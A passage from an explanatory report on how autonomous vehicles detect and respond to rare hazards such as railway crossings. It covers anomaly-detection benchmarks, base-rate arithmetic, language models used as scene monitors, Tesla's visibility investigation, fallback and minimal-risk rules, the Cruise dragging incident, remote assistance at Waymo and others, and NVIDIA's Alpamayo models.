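| PEBAL (2022) | 49.1 / 40.8 | 5.0 / 12.7 | Not listed |
| RbA (2023) | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 | 70.8 / 6.3 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 | 74.8 / 2.7 |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6 / 7.7 | 94.5 / 0.05 | Not listed |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6 / 4.7 | 94.4 / 0.1 | Not listed |
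| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.5 |
| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 | 77.8 / 11.6 |

Progress since 2022 has been large, but PixOOD's results are a reason for caution. It is far ahead on Lost & Found and has the highest AP in the same paper's comparison on a third dataset, RoadAnomaly. But to find 95% of the larger anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan, it flags more than half of ordinary pixels. So a novelty detector can itself be brittle, and a company that tested PixOOD only on the other datasets would not have seen this weakness.

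LARAD has a milder version of the problem. Its false-alarm rate is 0.07% on one set of small obstacles and 11.6% on another. Mu and colleagues call its lower AP on Lost & Found an expected trade-off, because the method relies on scene layout and is less sensitive to very small, isolated objects. They may be right, but this doesn't explain why the method did so well on the other set of small obstacles.

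Claims to the best result also depend on which methods are compared. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 75.0% on Lost & Found as the highest among the methods it considers, but Mu and colleagues list 93.6% for PixOOD. On the larger anomalies of SegmentMeIfYouCan, it reports an AP of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9%. Delić and colleagues claim the state of the art on that benchmark's small obstacles.

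Scores for whole objects tend to be lower than scores for pixels. On the larger anomalies, a 2023 method called Mask2Anomaly has an AP of 88.7% in the comparison by Mu and colleagues. But *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a score of 60.4% for the overlap between the regions the method marks and the actual objects. The two measures are not directly comparable, but an object's outline matters for a car that has to steer around it.

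A pixel-level false-alarm rate also doesn't measure how often the car would stop. In images of about a million pixels, a rate of 0.07% means an average of roughly 730 false pixels per frame. They could form a small false object in every frame, or a large one in a few frames and none in the rest.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one scene in 100,000 is truly hazardous, and a detector raises an alarm in 95% of hazardous scenes and 5% of ordinary ones. The share of alarms that are real is

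$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.05 \times 0.99999} \approx \frac{1}{5{,}300}.$$

In ten million scenes containing 100 real hazards, the detector would find 95 of the hazards and raise about 500,000 false alarms. When a detector looks for something rare enough, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones, which is known as the base-rate problem.

If each scene lasts ten seconds, a car that stops at every alarm makes about 18 needless stops an hour and one justified stop in nearly 300 hours of driving. If a train strike again counts as 1,000 walking-pace bumps, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if a needless stop does less than about a fifth of the harm of one bump. Even if every real hazard were as bad as a train, that might be true on a quiet street but is much less likely on a freeway. On a grade crossing, a needless stop creates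 the risk of a train strike that the alarm was meant to prevent. Even where stopping at every alarm reduced total harm, passengers would soon give up a service that stopped so often.

For half of its alarms to be real, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 105,000 ordinary scenes. Engineers could get closer by requiring the alarm to last for several frames, but consecutive frames are so similar that a false alarm in one usually continues into the next. They could also make the car respond more mildly, for example by leaving a larger gap, so that a false alarm does little harm.

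Anomalies are far more common in benchmarks than hazards are on real roads. *ReinSeg* uses a lidar test set, assembled specifically to test for anomalies, in which 87,499 of 193,879,969 points are anomalous, or about one in 2,200. If a detector caught 95% of the anomalous points and wrongly flagged 5% of the normal ones, about one in 118 of the points it flagged would be anomalous. At the same rates, that share would be even lower on real roads, where hazards are rarer.

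### Familiar objects in a dangerous arrangement

Most of the scores so far measure unfamiliar appearance. They suit a sofa on the road but not the car in the queue at the crossing, where the system labels every object confidently and correctly, so the novelty score is low everywhere. Researchers call such a scene a semantic anomaly, which *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes as familiar objects in unusual contexts. The term is easily confused with "semantic corner case", which means a new kind of object.

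Mu and colleagues address part of this problem. A traffic cone is harmless at the roadside and a hazard in the lane. Mu and colleagues argue that existing detectors miss the difference because researchers usually make training examples by pasting foreign objects into street scenes, which teaches the detectors to look for unusual texture. Their method instead takes objects that already belong in street scenes and moves them onto the road. After people removed implausible results, such as floating objects, more than 6,000 training images remained.

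The method still has two weaknesses in the track case. First, its anomaly search gives no weight to parts of the image where the network assigns a known class more than 90%, so it would mostly miss rails and cars that the network labels confidently. Second, the method learns that certain objects don't belong on the road, but a car does belong on a crossing and is in danger because it stays there.

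Reducing false alarms can make a detector miss real hazards. Delić and colleagues find the areas that match the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and set their anomaly score to the lowest value in the image. This prevents alarms over a drawing on the asphalt. But if the segmentation model labels embedded rails as road, they will get the lowest score too.

### Language models as monitors

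Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about what goes wrong at railway crossings, so several researchers have tried using them to judge whether a scene makes sense. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), a vision system lists the objects in the scene, and a language model reasons step by step about whether any of them could cause the driving software to make a mistake. This method should catch cases such as a stop sign pictured on a billboard, which a sign detector may correctly identify as a stop sign even though the car has no reason to stop.

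The paper tested this on a simulated self-driving system and on a robot that handles objects. It reports that the monitor recognised semantic anomalies effectively and that its explanations generally agreed with human reasoning. A monitor like this depends on the list it receives. If the vision system outputs "car, car, road" and omits the rails, or the fact that the car is standing on them, the language model lacks the information it needs to recognise the danger.

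Language models are also slow. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) tries to work around this with two stages. A fast detector turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the embedding's distance from those of normal operation. If the distance is too large, a language model starts assessing whether the anomaly matters. Meanwhile, the planner follows a path from which the machine can either continue or carry out a recovery plan. In one simulated drive, the detector raised an alarm, the language model judged the anomaly harmless, and the car continued as normal.

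The second stage could help a lot with the base-rate problem. If it confirmed 95% of real hazards and rejected 99% of false alarms, the two stages together would still detect about 90% of hazards. About one confirmed alarm in 56 would be real, compared with one in 5,300 for the first stage alone. This assumes that the stages' errors are independent, which is optimistic if both use the same cameras and similar models.

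For driving, the fast stage needed more work. In the paper's initial experiments, embeddings of the raw object descriptions were no more accurate than step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4V, a model that takes in images as well as text. The researchers then tried other versions, including one that embedded the images directly.

A delay of a few seconds may be tolerable at a crossing with working signals. A bigger concern is that the first stage might not react at all, because stopping on the rails behind a queue resembles thousands of normal stops in traffic. Engineers could have the car consult the language model at every crossing on the map, but the simple rule about free space on the far side would do the same job faster.

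*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* tested several newer models on real driving edge cases and concluded that they could usefully complement the driving system. Its findings are qualitative, and people had already classified every case in its set as an anomaly. The test can therefore show whether a model notices real problems but not how often it would flag an ordinary street by mistake, so a monitor that called everything anomalous would pass.

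Mu and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that models that combine vision and language do not explicitly represent spatial relationships and so struggle to judge whether an object is in a reasonable place. The disagreement is partly about which step fails. A language model given the sentence "the car has stopped on the rails and the road ahead is blocked" would very likely identify the danger. Producing that sentence reliably from a camera image is harder, and the 2023 and 2025 papers cover this step less.

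### What mathematics can and cannot guarantee

Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, an algorithm that trains only on familiar data isn't guaranteed to come close to the best possible detector, no matter how much of that data it gets.

One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose images of one car close behind another, with rails underneath, make up 1% of ordinary scenes. In one city they also make up half of all hazardous scenes, and in another city none. If the false-alarm rate and the missed-hazard rate count equally, a detector should flag these images in the first city and ignore them in the second. But the ordinary training data are the same in both cities, so an algorithm that learns only from them will produce the same response in both and be wrong in one.

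The paper also proved that detection can be impossible to learn in some settings even when the inputs don't overlap, because of limits on the functions the model can represent. One of its positive results is that a sufficiently flexible model can learn to separate inputs that don't overlap if there are only finitely many possible inputs. Digital images are technically finite in number, but there are so many that this result is of little practical help. The results don't rule out useful detectors for particular hazards, but they do mean that a detector needs some assumption about what the hazards look like, or some examples of them.

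Conformal prediction offers a guarantee of a different kind. Engineers record the novelty scores of $n$ ordinary scenes that they did not use in training, choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, and set the threshold at the score whose rank from the bottom is

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 999 scenes and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. If the next ordinary scene comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 50 in 1,000. This limit holds for any scoring method, even a bad one.

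The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new scene in among the old ones would not change the probabilities. Driving often violates this because frames from one trip resemble each other, the seasons change, and companies move their cars to other cities. Some versions of the method correct for such shifts, but a company would first have to know how the new conditions differ from the old ones.

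Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate. A car that does 90% of its driving by day, with a 1% false-alarm rate, and 10% at dusk, with a 41% rate, still meets the 5% target. The guarantee also covers only false alarms in ordinary scenes. A similar guarantee for detecting hazards would need a sample of hazards exchangeable with future ones, and no such sample exists for hazards that nobody has encountered.

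### Does Tesla's software detect its own poor vision?

A situation can also be beyond a machine because its sensors are working badly. Low sun, fog or dust can obscure objects that the machine would otherwise recognise. Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla moved away from radar in 2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is supposed to alert the driver when the cameras can no longer support safe driving.

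US regulators suspect that this system sometimes fails. Their investigation is separate from the one into FSD at red lights. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA published two documents titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One closed a preliminary evaluation that had begun in October 2024 with four reported crashes. The other opened engineering analysis EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

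In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A late alert is of little use to a supervising driver, because many drivers take more than a second to start braking and a car at 70 mph covers 31 metres every second.

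Tesla began developing an update to the system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. It apparently would not have changed the other six. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

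Tesla has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March the agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for many of the quantities needed to evaluate a novelty detector. They include the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, the time between the onset of poor visibility and its detection, and counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the system. The agency also asks what Tesla changed from April 2023 onwards to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes involved trade-offs. If Tesla reduced false alarms by raising a threshold, it would have missed more real cases unless the confidence score itself improved.

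An update in 2024 changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla has not publicly explained the change, but one possible reason is that the alert gave frequent false alarms.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own analysis of hazards that cameras miss and radar detects. Electrek is guessing from the title and acknowledges that it doesn't know the contents. NHTSA says only that the document appears relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek also quotes private messages in which Elon Musk defended removing radar because cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal worse. Both views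 could be right in different conditions, since a radar that adds noise on a clear day might still detect a stopped truck in fog.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", driver alerts and false braking. The extension did not cover the request for the detector's true and false positives.

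On 13 October, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed to the crash. Digital Trends describes the EA26002 investigation as still under way, and no recall or closure had become public by early December 2026.

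## Is it safe to stop and call for help?

When a driverless car's software detects a situation it can't handle, the car usually stops or pulls over and sends a request for help to a person in a remote office. This works well on a quiet street, but whether it works on a railway crossing depends on where the car stops and how soon somebody answers.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition?

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of automation, treats driving and responding to a breakdown as separate abilities. The response, called the fallback, begins when something the car needs to drive fails, or when the car leaves its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed to drive in. At Level 4, the software must be able to complete the fallback and reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help. In SAE's example, a car with a fault turns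 on its hazard lights, steers to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. At Level 3, where the software drives but a person must take over on request, the software may be able to do the same when there is a free shoulder, but it can't be relied on to do so.

A failure can also disable the driving software altogether. SAE has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for when the vehicle's other systems then bring it to a controlled stop in its path. If that path crosses a railway, the car may stop on the rails.

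The J3016 standard is vague about how safe a minimal risk condition has to be. In an essay for Stanford CIS (2022), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that the standard lets this condition vary with the failure and the driving situation. He argues that this makes the definition of Level 4 circular. If the condition is whatever state a system can reach, a system that can only stop in its lane always reaches it and so counts as Level 4.

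Smith proposed splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given all its limits, including those of its driving software. The expected condition is what a sound driving system should reach in the same vehicle and place. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both may be a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the software may again only be able to stop in the lane. But the vehicle could still reach the shoulder, so the expected condition is a stop there, and in Smith's terms the driving system has failed.

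A car in working order fails this test if it stops on a railway because its software can't handle the situation. Smith's proposed minimum would require a car to stop outside any active traffic lane unless the vehicle or its surroundings prevent it. He doesn't mention railways, and a car could satisfy that wording by stopping on a shoulder that runs across the tracks, where a train could hit it.

International rules are changing the term. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, lists a draft amendment from May that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is a weaker requirement than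 "minimal", since a car can reduce its risk and still be somewhere dangerous. But manufacturers must also demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News (2026), and they would struggle to argue that a working car may reasonably stop on a railway.

### Why the car may have to keep working

A fail-safe machine is safe once it stops working, like a lift whose brakes have clamped onto the rails. A fail-operational machine has to keep working after a fault until it reaches safety, like an aircraft that loses an engine over the sea. A self-driving car can be fail-safe in a car park, but on a crossing or in a fast lane it needs to be fail-operational. SAE allows for this by letting a car drive at reduced speed during the fallback and even leave its operational design domain for a while.

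Backup equipment helps a lot because it only has to last a short time. Suppose a car has two independent driving computers, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours, and needs 30 seconds to reach a shoulder. The chance that the second computer fails during those 30 seconds is

$$\frac{30}{3600 \times 10{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}200{,}000}.$$

Clearing a single track takes about 4.5 seconds, so the chance there is even smaller. But the calculation assumes the two computers fail for unrelated reasons. If both run the same software and that software misreads the scene, the backup will make the same mistake.

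Stopping in a live traffic lane is dangerous because drivers behind need room to react and brake. At 65 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 metres to stop. Drivers may not see a car stopped just past a bend from that far away. Stopping in an ambulance's path harms the person waiting for it, who may be streets away. The car's sensors may not detect the ambulance before the car decides to stop, just as they may not detect a train that has yet to arrive.

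### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

Pulling over can also be a mistake. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, which published the report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

The Cruise car braked, hit her at about 19 mph and stopped with her underneath it. It then moved off to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

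According to Exponent, the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is reasonable after a minor side impact, because anyone the car had hit would be next to it. A side camera showed the woman's legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her. The car finally stopped because of a mismatch between its wheel speeds, which the software treated as a fault.

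The fallback relied on the same perception that had just lost track of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash, and its parent company, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A rule to always stay put after a collision would have spared her much of the harm, but it would be wrong for a car that somebody has bumped onto a railway. The software therefore has to assess the situation before choosing a fallback.

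After a later collision, a person made part of that judgement. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars. The car came to rest in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. However, Waymo has said that it designed its cars to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from a person. It did not explain how they first check that nobody is underneath.

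### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox sent their own letters. The process they describe is broadly the same:

1. The driving software sends a request when it meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. Waymo's software also does this in some cases where it could confidently continue. At Tesla, a passenger can ask for help too.
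2. A dispatch system passes the request to a free agent. Waymo's agents need a certificate for each type of request. They don't watch particular cars between requests, whereas Zoox's staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it.
3. The agent examines the scene. Zoox's staff have access to what the sensors pick up, including sound, and to what the car intends to do. Motional's staff get the outside cameras and sensors but nothing from the cabin.
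4. The agent answers a question, approves the car's plan or suggests a different path. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour.
5. The driving software checks the advice against its own sensor data, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates. Tesla is the only one of the seven that allows this in service. In its letter, Tesla describes it as a last resort that starts from a standstill and is limited to 10 mph. Waymo has a much more restricted tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, it had used the tool only in training.

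This makes it unlikely that anyone drove the Waymo car off the tracks in Phoenix from a remote office. Before the car in San Diego broke through a lowered gate, an agent could have suggested reversing, but the software would still have had to accept a path through the gate.

### Who answers, and from where?

The companies were more willing to give their locations than their workloads. The table combines their letters with the follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way and excludes the time a person needs to think.

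| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 within the US, 250 from abroad (medians) |
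| Zoox | Several US centres | At worst 333 |

Waymo was the only company to give a staffing figure. About 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026). That is roughly 43 cars per agent, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. The company's letter to Markey lists the ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, even though it gives both numbers.

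About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. Its specialists in collisions and other emergencies are all in the United States.

### Is help fast enough for a crossing?

At a crossing with working signals, a car may have only 20 seconds from the first flash of the lights. Remote help gets it off the tracks in time only if

$$t_{\text{request}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{move}} \le 20\ \text{seconds}.$$

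The time needed to call for help and clear the tracks is the sum of the delay before the software sends a request, the wait for an available agent, the time the agent needs to understand the scene and answer, the signal delay in both directions, and the drive off the tracks. The drive takes about 4.5 seconds and the signal delay on the link to the Philippines about 0.5, which leaves 15 seconds for the other three steps.

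A tenth of a second more or less of signal delay hardly matters in that sum, though Markey's report emphasizes the delay. The report cites research that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The delay is therefore a more serious concern for Tesla, which allows remote driving and gave no figure for its delay.

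Understanding the scene probably takes much longer. Waymo wrote that advice takes an average of "a matter of seconds" to arrive after a request, including the time for the link and the agent's response. Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that an agent may need tens of seconds or longer to grasp a complex scene.

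Both could be right, because Waymo's requests include simple checks of whether a car is clean or occupied. If 95% of requests take 4 seconds and the other 5% take a minute, the average is 6.8 seconds. A request from a car stuck between two gates is more likely to be among the slow 5%.

The available controls also take time to use. Even if Waymo allowed its tool to be used at crossings, the tool would need about 17 seconds to move a car 15 metres at 2 mph. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, the same move would take about five seconds once the operator had connected and understood the scene.

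On these numbers, an agent could sometimes help in time at a signalled crossing, if one was free and the car sent its request as soon as it got stuck. The chances are better at a crossing with a longer warning. But relying mainly on an agent would be reckless. The car should start to leave by itself if it can, and send the request while moving.

### When the help was slow or wrong

The delivery robot in Miami reportedly spent 15 minutes on the tracks, 45 times the minimum warning time at a signalled crossing. If that estimate is right, a fast data link would not have saved the robot, because somebody still had to notice the danger and act.

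A Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. NTSB places the agent in Novi, Michigan. Markey's office questioned whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The lack of a US licence is an unlikely explanation, since the agents without one work in the Philippines. Outdated images are possible, but NTSB has not said what the agent saw or why the answer was wrong.

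The Austin case is better evidence against the claim, made by all seven companies, that their software would not follow unsafe advice. The software can reject advice that conflicts with something it has detected, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. But there it had asked for help because it was unsure about the bus, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Similarly, if an agent wrongly told a car at a crossing that the gate was stuck and no train was coming, the software might have no contrary evidence until the train came into view.

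### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they occasionally send a request for a person to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow answers added to the congestion.

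City officials described the consequences at a hearing the following March. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in all its cities two months later, so the total may include repeat stops by the same cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of those cars.

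At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In one case, the city waited almost an hour for a response from Waymo. SFCTA doesn't report what happened to the ambulance's patient, so it is unclear whether the delay caused harm.

Outsiders initially had several explanations. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had also knocked out mobile phone networks, which could have cut the cars off from the agents who help them. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered that possibility and two others: the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking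 others, so an agent might have needed to move one particular car first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

Waymo's account of a backlog best fits Smith's last explanation, though it doesn't rule out that some cars also lost their connection. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

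The human part of the system can be brittle too, because a help desk can become overloaded abruptly. For example, 70 agents who each need 30 seconds per request can together answer 140 a minute. If 126 requests a minute arrive at random, the average wait for a free agent is only about one second. At 160 a minute, an increase of 27%, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait more than four minutes, which is too long to help a car on a railway.

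Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check in the conditions where Waymo had thought one was needed. The company presumably judged that the cars were usually right about dark signals, and the 7,000 crossings give that some support.

The fix is also specific to power cuts. An earthquake could block roads, break the phone network and put many cars in unfamiliar situations at once. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

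Smith, by contrast, thinks that if a car waiting for remote help pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably a better description than Level 4. That seems right for the cars that blocked intersections, since most had no reported physical fault and a competent driver could have moved them.

### The helper in the driver's seat

With Level 2 driver assistance, the person who can help is already in the car, with a direct view of the road and full control, so the car doesn't have to wait in a queue for help. But the software often sends no request, so the driver has to notice the problem themselves, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong.

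Experiments suggest that drivers can take over quickly if something alerts them. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues reviewed 129 studies and found an average takeover time of just under three seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. At a crossing with 20 seconds' warning, a three-second takeover followed by a 4.5-second drive off the tracks leaves more than 12 seconds to spare.

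However, people in these experiments know they are being tested, and the takeover usually begins with an alarm. Crashes are better evidence of what inattentive drivers do. When NHTSA closed an earlier investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. These crashes show that having time to react is not enough if the driver isn't watching, but they can't give a failure rate because the count leaves out the times drivers intervened successfully.

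The Uber crash in Tempe showed that even people paid to supervise can be inattentive. SAE notes that some Level 2 cars brake to a full stop when the driver is inattentive. If the driver has fallen asleep near a crossing, the car could stop on the rails.

Level 3 rules give the driver more time. UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car starts its own fallback. Ten seconds is half the minimum warning time at a US rail crossing. A company offering a Level 3 system on roads that cross railways would have to make sure that the waiting period could not run out while the car was on the tracks.

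### Does remote help have to prove itself?

Koopman thinks driverless services need remote assistance. He argues that there are too many kinds of rare situation for developers to train for them all, and that a person's common sense can cover many of the rest. On this view, a robotaxi service is a hybrid of computer and human driver, and its safety depends on both. He doesn't object to this, provided the companies can show that the human part works.

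He lists four requirements. The car must know when to request help, the agent must understand the situation, there must be enough time and control to resolve it, and agents must rarely make dangerous mistakes. If each requirement were met 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be met only 81% of the time.

The incidents fit this list fairly well. Cruise's software chose to pull over without recognising that it needed help, the agent in Austin gave a wrong answer, and the agents in San Francisco ran out of time. Koopman claims that every incident in the news is a failure of one of the four. That is nearly true by definition, because any mistake the car makes alone can count as a failure to request help. The claim also leaves out remedies that need no helper, such as waiting to enter a crossing until the far side is clear.

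His requirement that the car detect when it needs help is the hardest to meet, because a hazard can look familiar, as a queue on a railway can to a novelty detector. More agents would not help a car that never contacts them. Lowering the software's threshold for requesting help would catch more real problems, but it would also increase the number of requests waiting for an agent.

The operators reply that their vehicles are safe without remote help. Aurora requires that its trucks be no less safe if nobody answers a request for help, and says a truck would then carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional says it doesn't use remote help as a failsafe and that no crash or near miss has resulted from remote help. Zoox says its cars can pull over without a connection. Waymo adds that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that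 requests per mile have fallen.

Waymo also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote programme in 2025. According to Waymo, the auditors visited a site, examined the programme's training and practices, and confirmed that these followed an industry guideline. This is useful evidence that the programme is well run, but Waymo's summary does not include how quickly agents respond in an emergency or how often they are wrong. A few weeks after Waymo announced the audit, its agents were overwhelmed in San Francisco.

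The operators argue convincingly that a car about to hit a child must brake without waiting for a remote worker in Arizona, but they are less convincing about cars that have already stopped in a bad place. Their argument assumes that a car can always reach a safe state without help, and many cars in San Francisco did not. Aurora's trucks may have an easier task than city taxis because freeways usually have a shoulder to stop on.

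A falling number of requests is also ambiguous. Motional reports that the share of its remote interactions involving unusual stationary obstacles has fallen from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% now, because its software has become better at driving around them. That is progress, but as the software takes over the easy cases, the remaining requests are probably harder on average, and agents may need longer for each one.

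Outsiders would need the average and slowest response times, the share of wrong answers, and separate figures for cars stopped in dangerous places. Waymo already measures its agents' correctness and handling time. But all seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their staff step in, and Waymo also withheld its records of any crashes or near misses in which remote help played a part.

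## Do models that reason about a scene handle rare hazards better?

A remote agent can help a stuck car mainly because people know things that driving software usually doesn't represent, such as what a railway is for. Several companies are trying to add this knowledge to the software. When the chipmaker NVIDIA launched its Alpamayo driving models in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they would allow cars to "think through rare scenarios", according to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026).

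Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in images and text and output movements, sometimes with written reasoning. Developers usually build these models on a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and images, some of it about trains.

### From camera images to a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first model in the family, describes three steps:

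1. An encoder converts the camera images into tokens, lists of numbers that the language model can process in the same way as words. The model also receives the car's recent motion and sometimes a route instruction.
2. The language model writes a short explanation, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation. It gives a driving decision and its causes, for example that the car should move right because construction barriers block the left of its lane.
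3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in five or ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature. At ten pairs per second, they describe a path 6.4 seconds long.

If $o$ stands for the images and motion, $r$ for the written reasoning and $u$ for the path, the model's output has the probability

$$p(r, u \mid o) = p(r \mid o)\,p(u \mid r, o).$$

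The last factor contains $o$ as well as $r$. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert reads the language model's stored internal values for the images, the motion history and the prompt, as well as for the reasoning. This is a sensible precaution because the car can avoid a pedestrian whom the explanation left out, but it also means that the path need not follow the explanation.

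NVIDIA used 700,000 video segments to teach the model to write explanations. People labelled some of them, and large models such as GPT-5 labelled others. These models had to find the causes of each decision in the two seconds of video before it, so that the labels wouldn't include things the driver could not have known. A crossing can therefore be labelled as a cause, but a train that arrives half a minute after the decision can't.

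### Where the knowledge about trains could get lost

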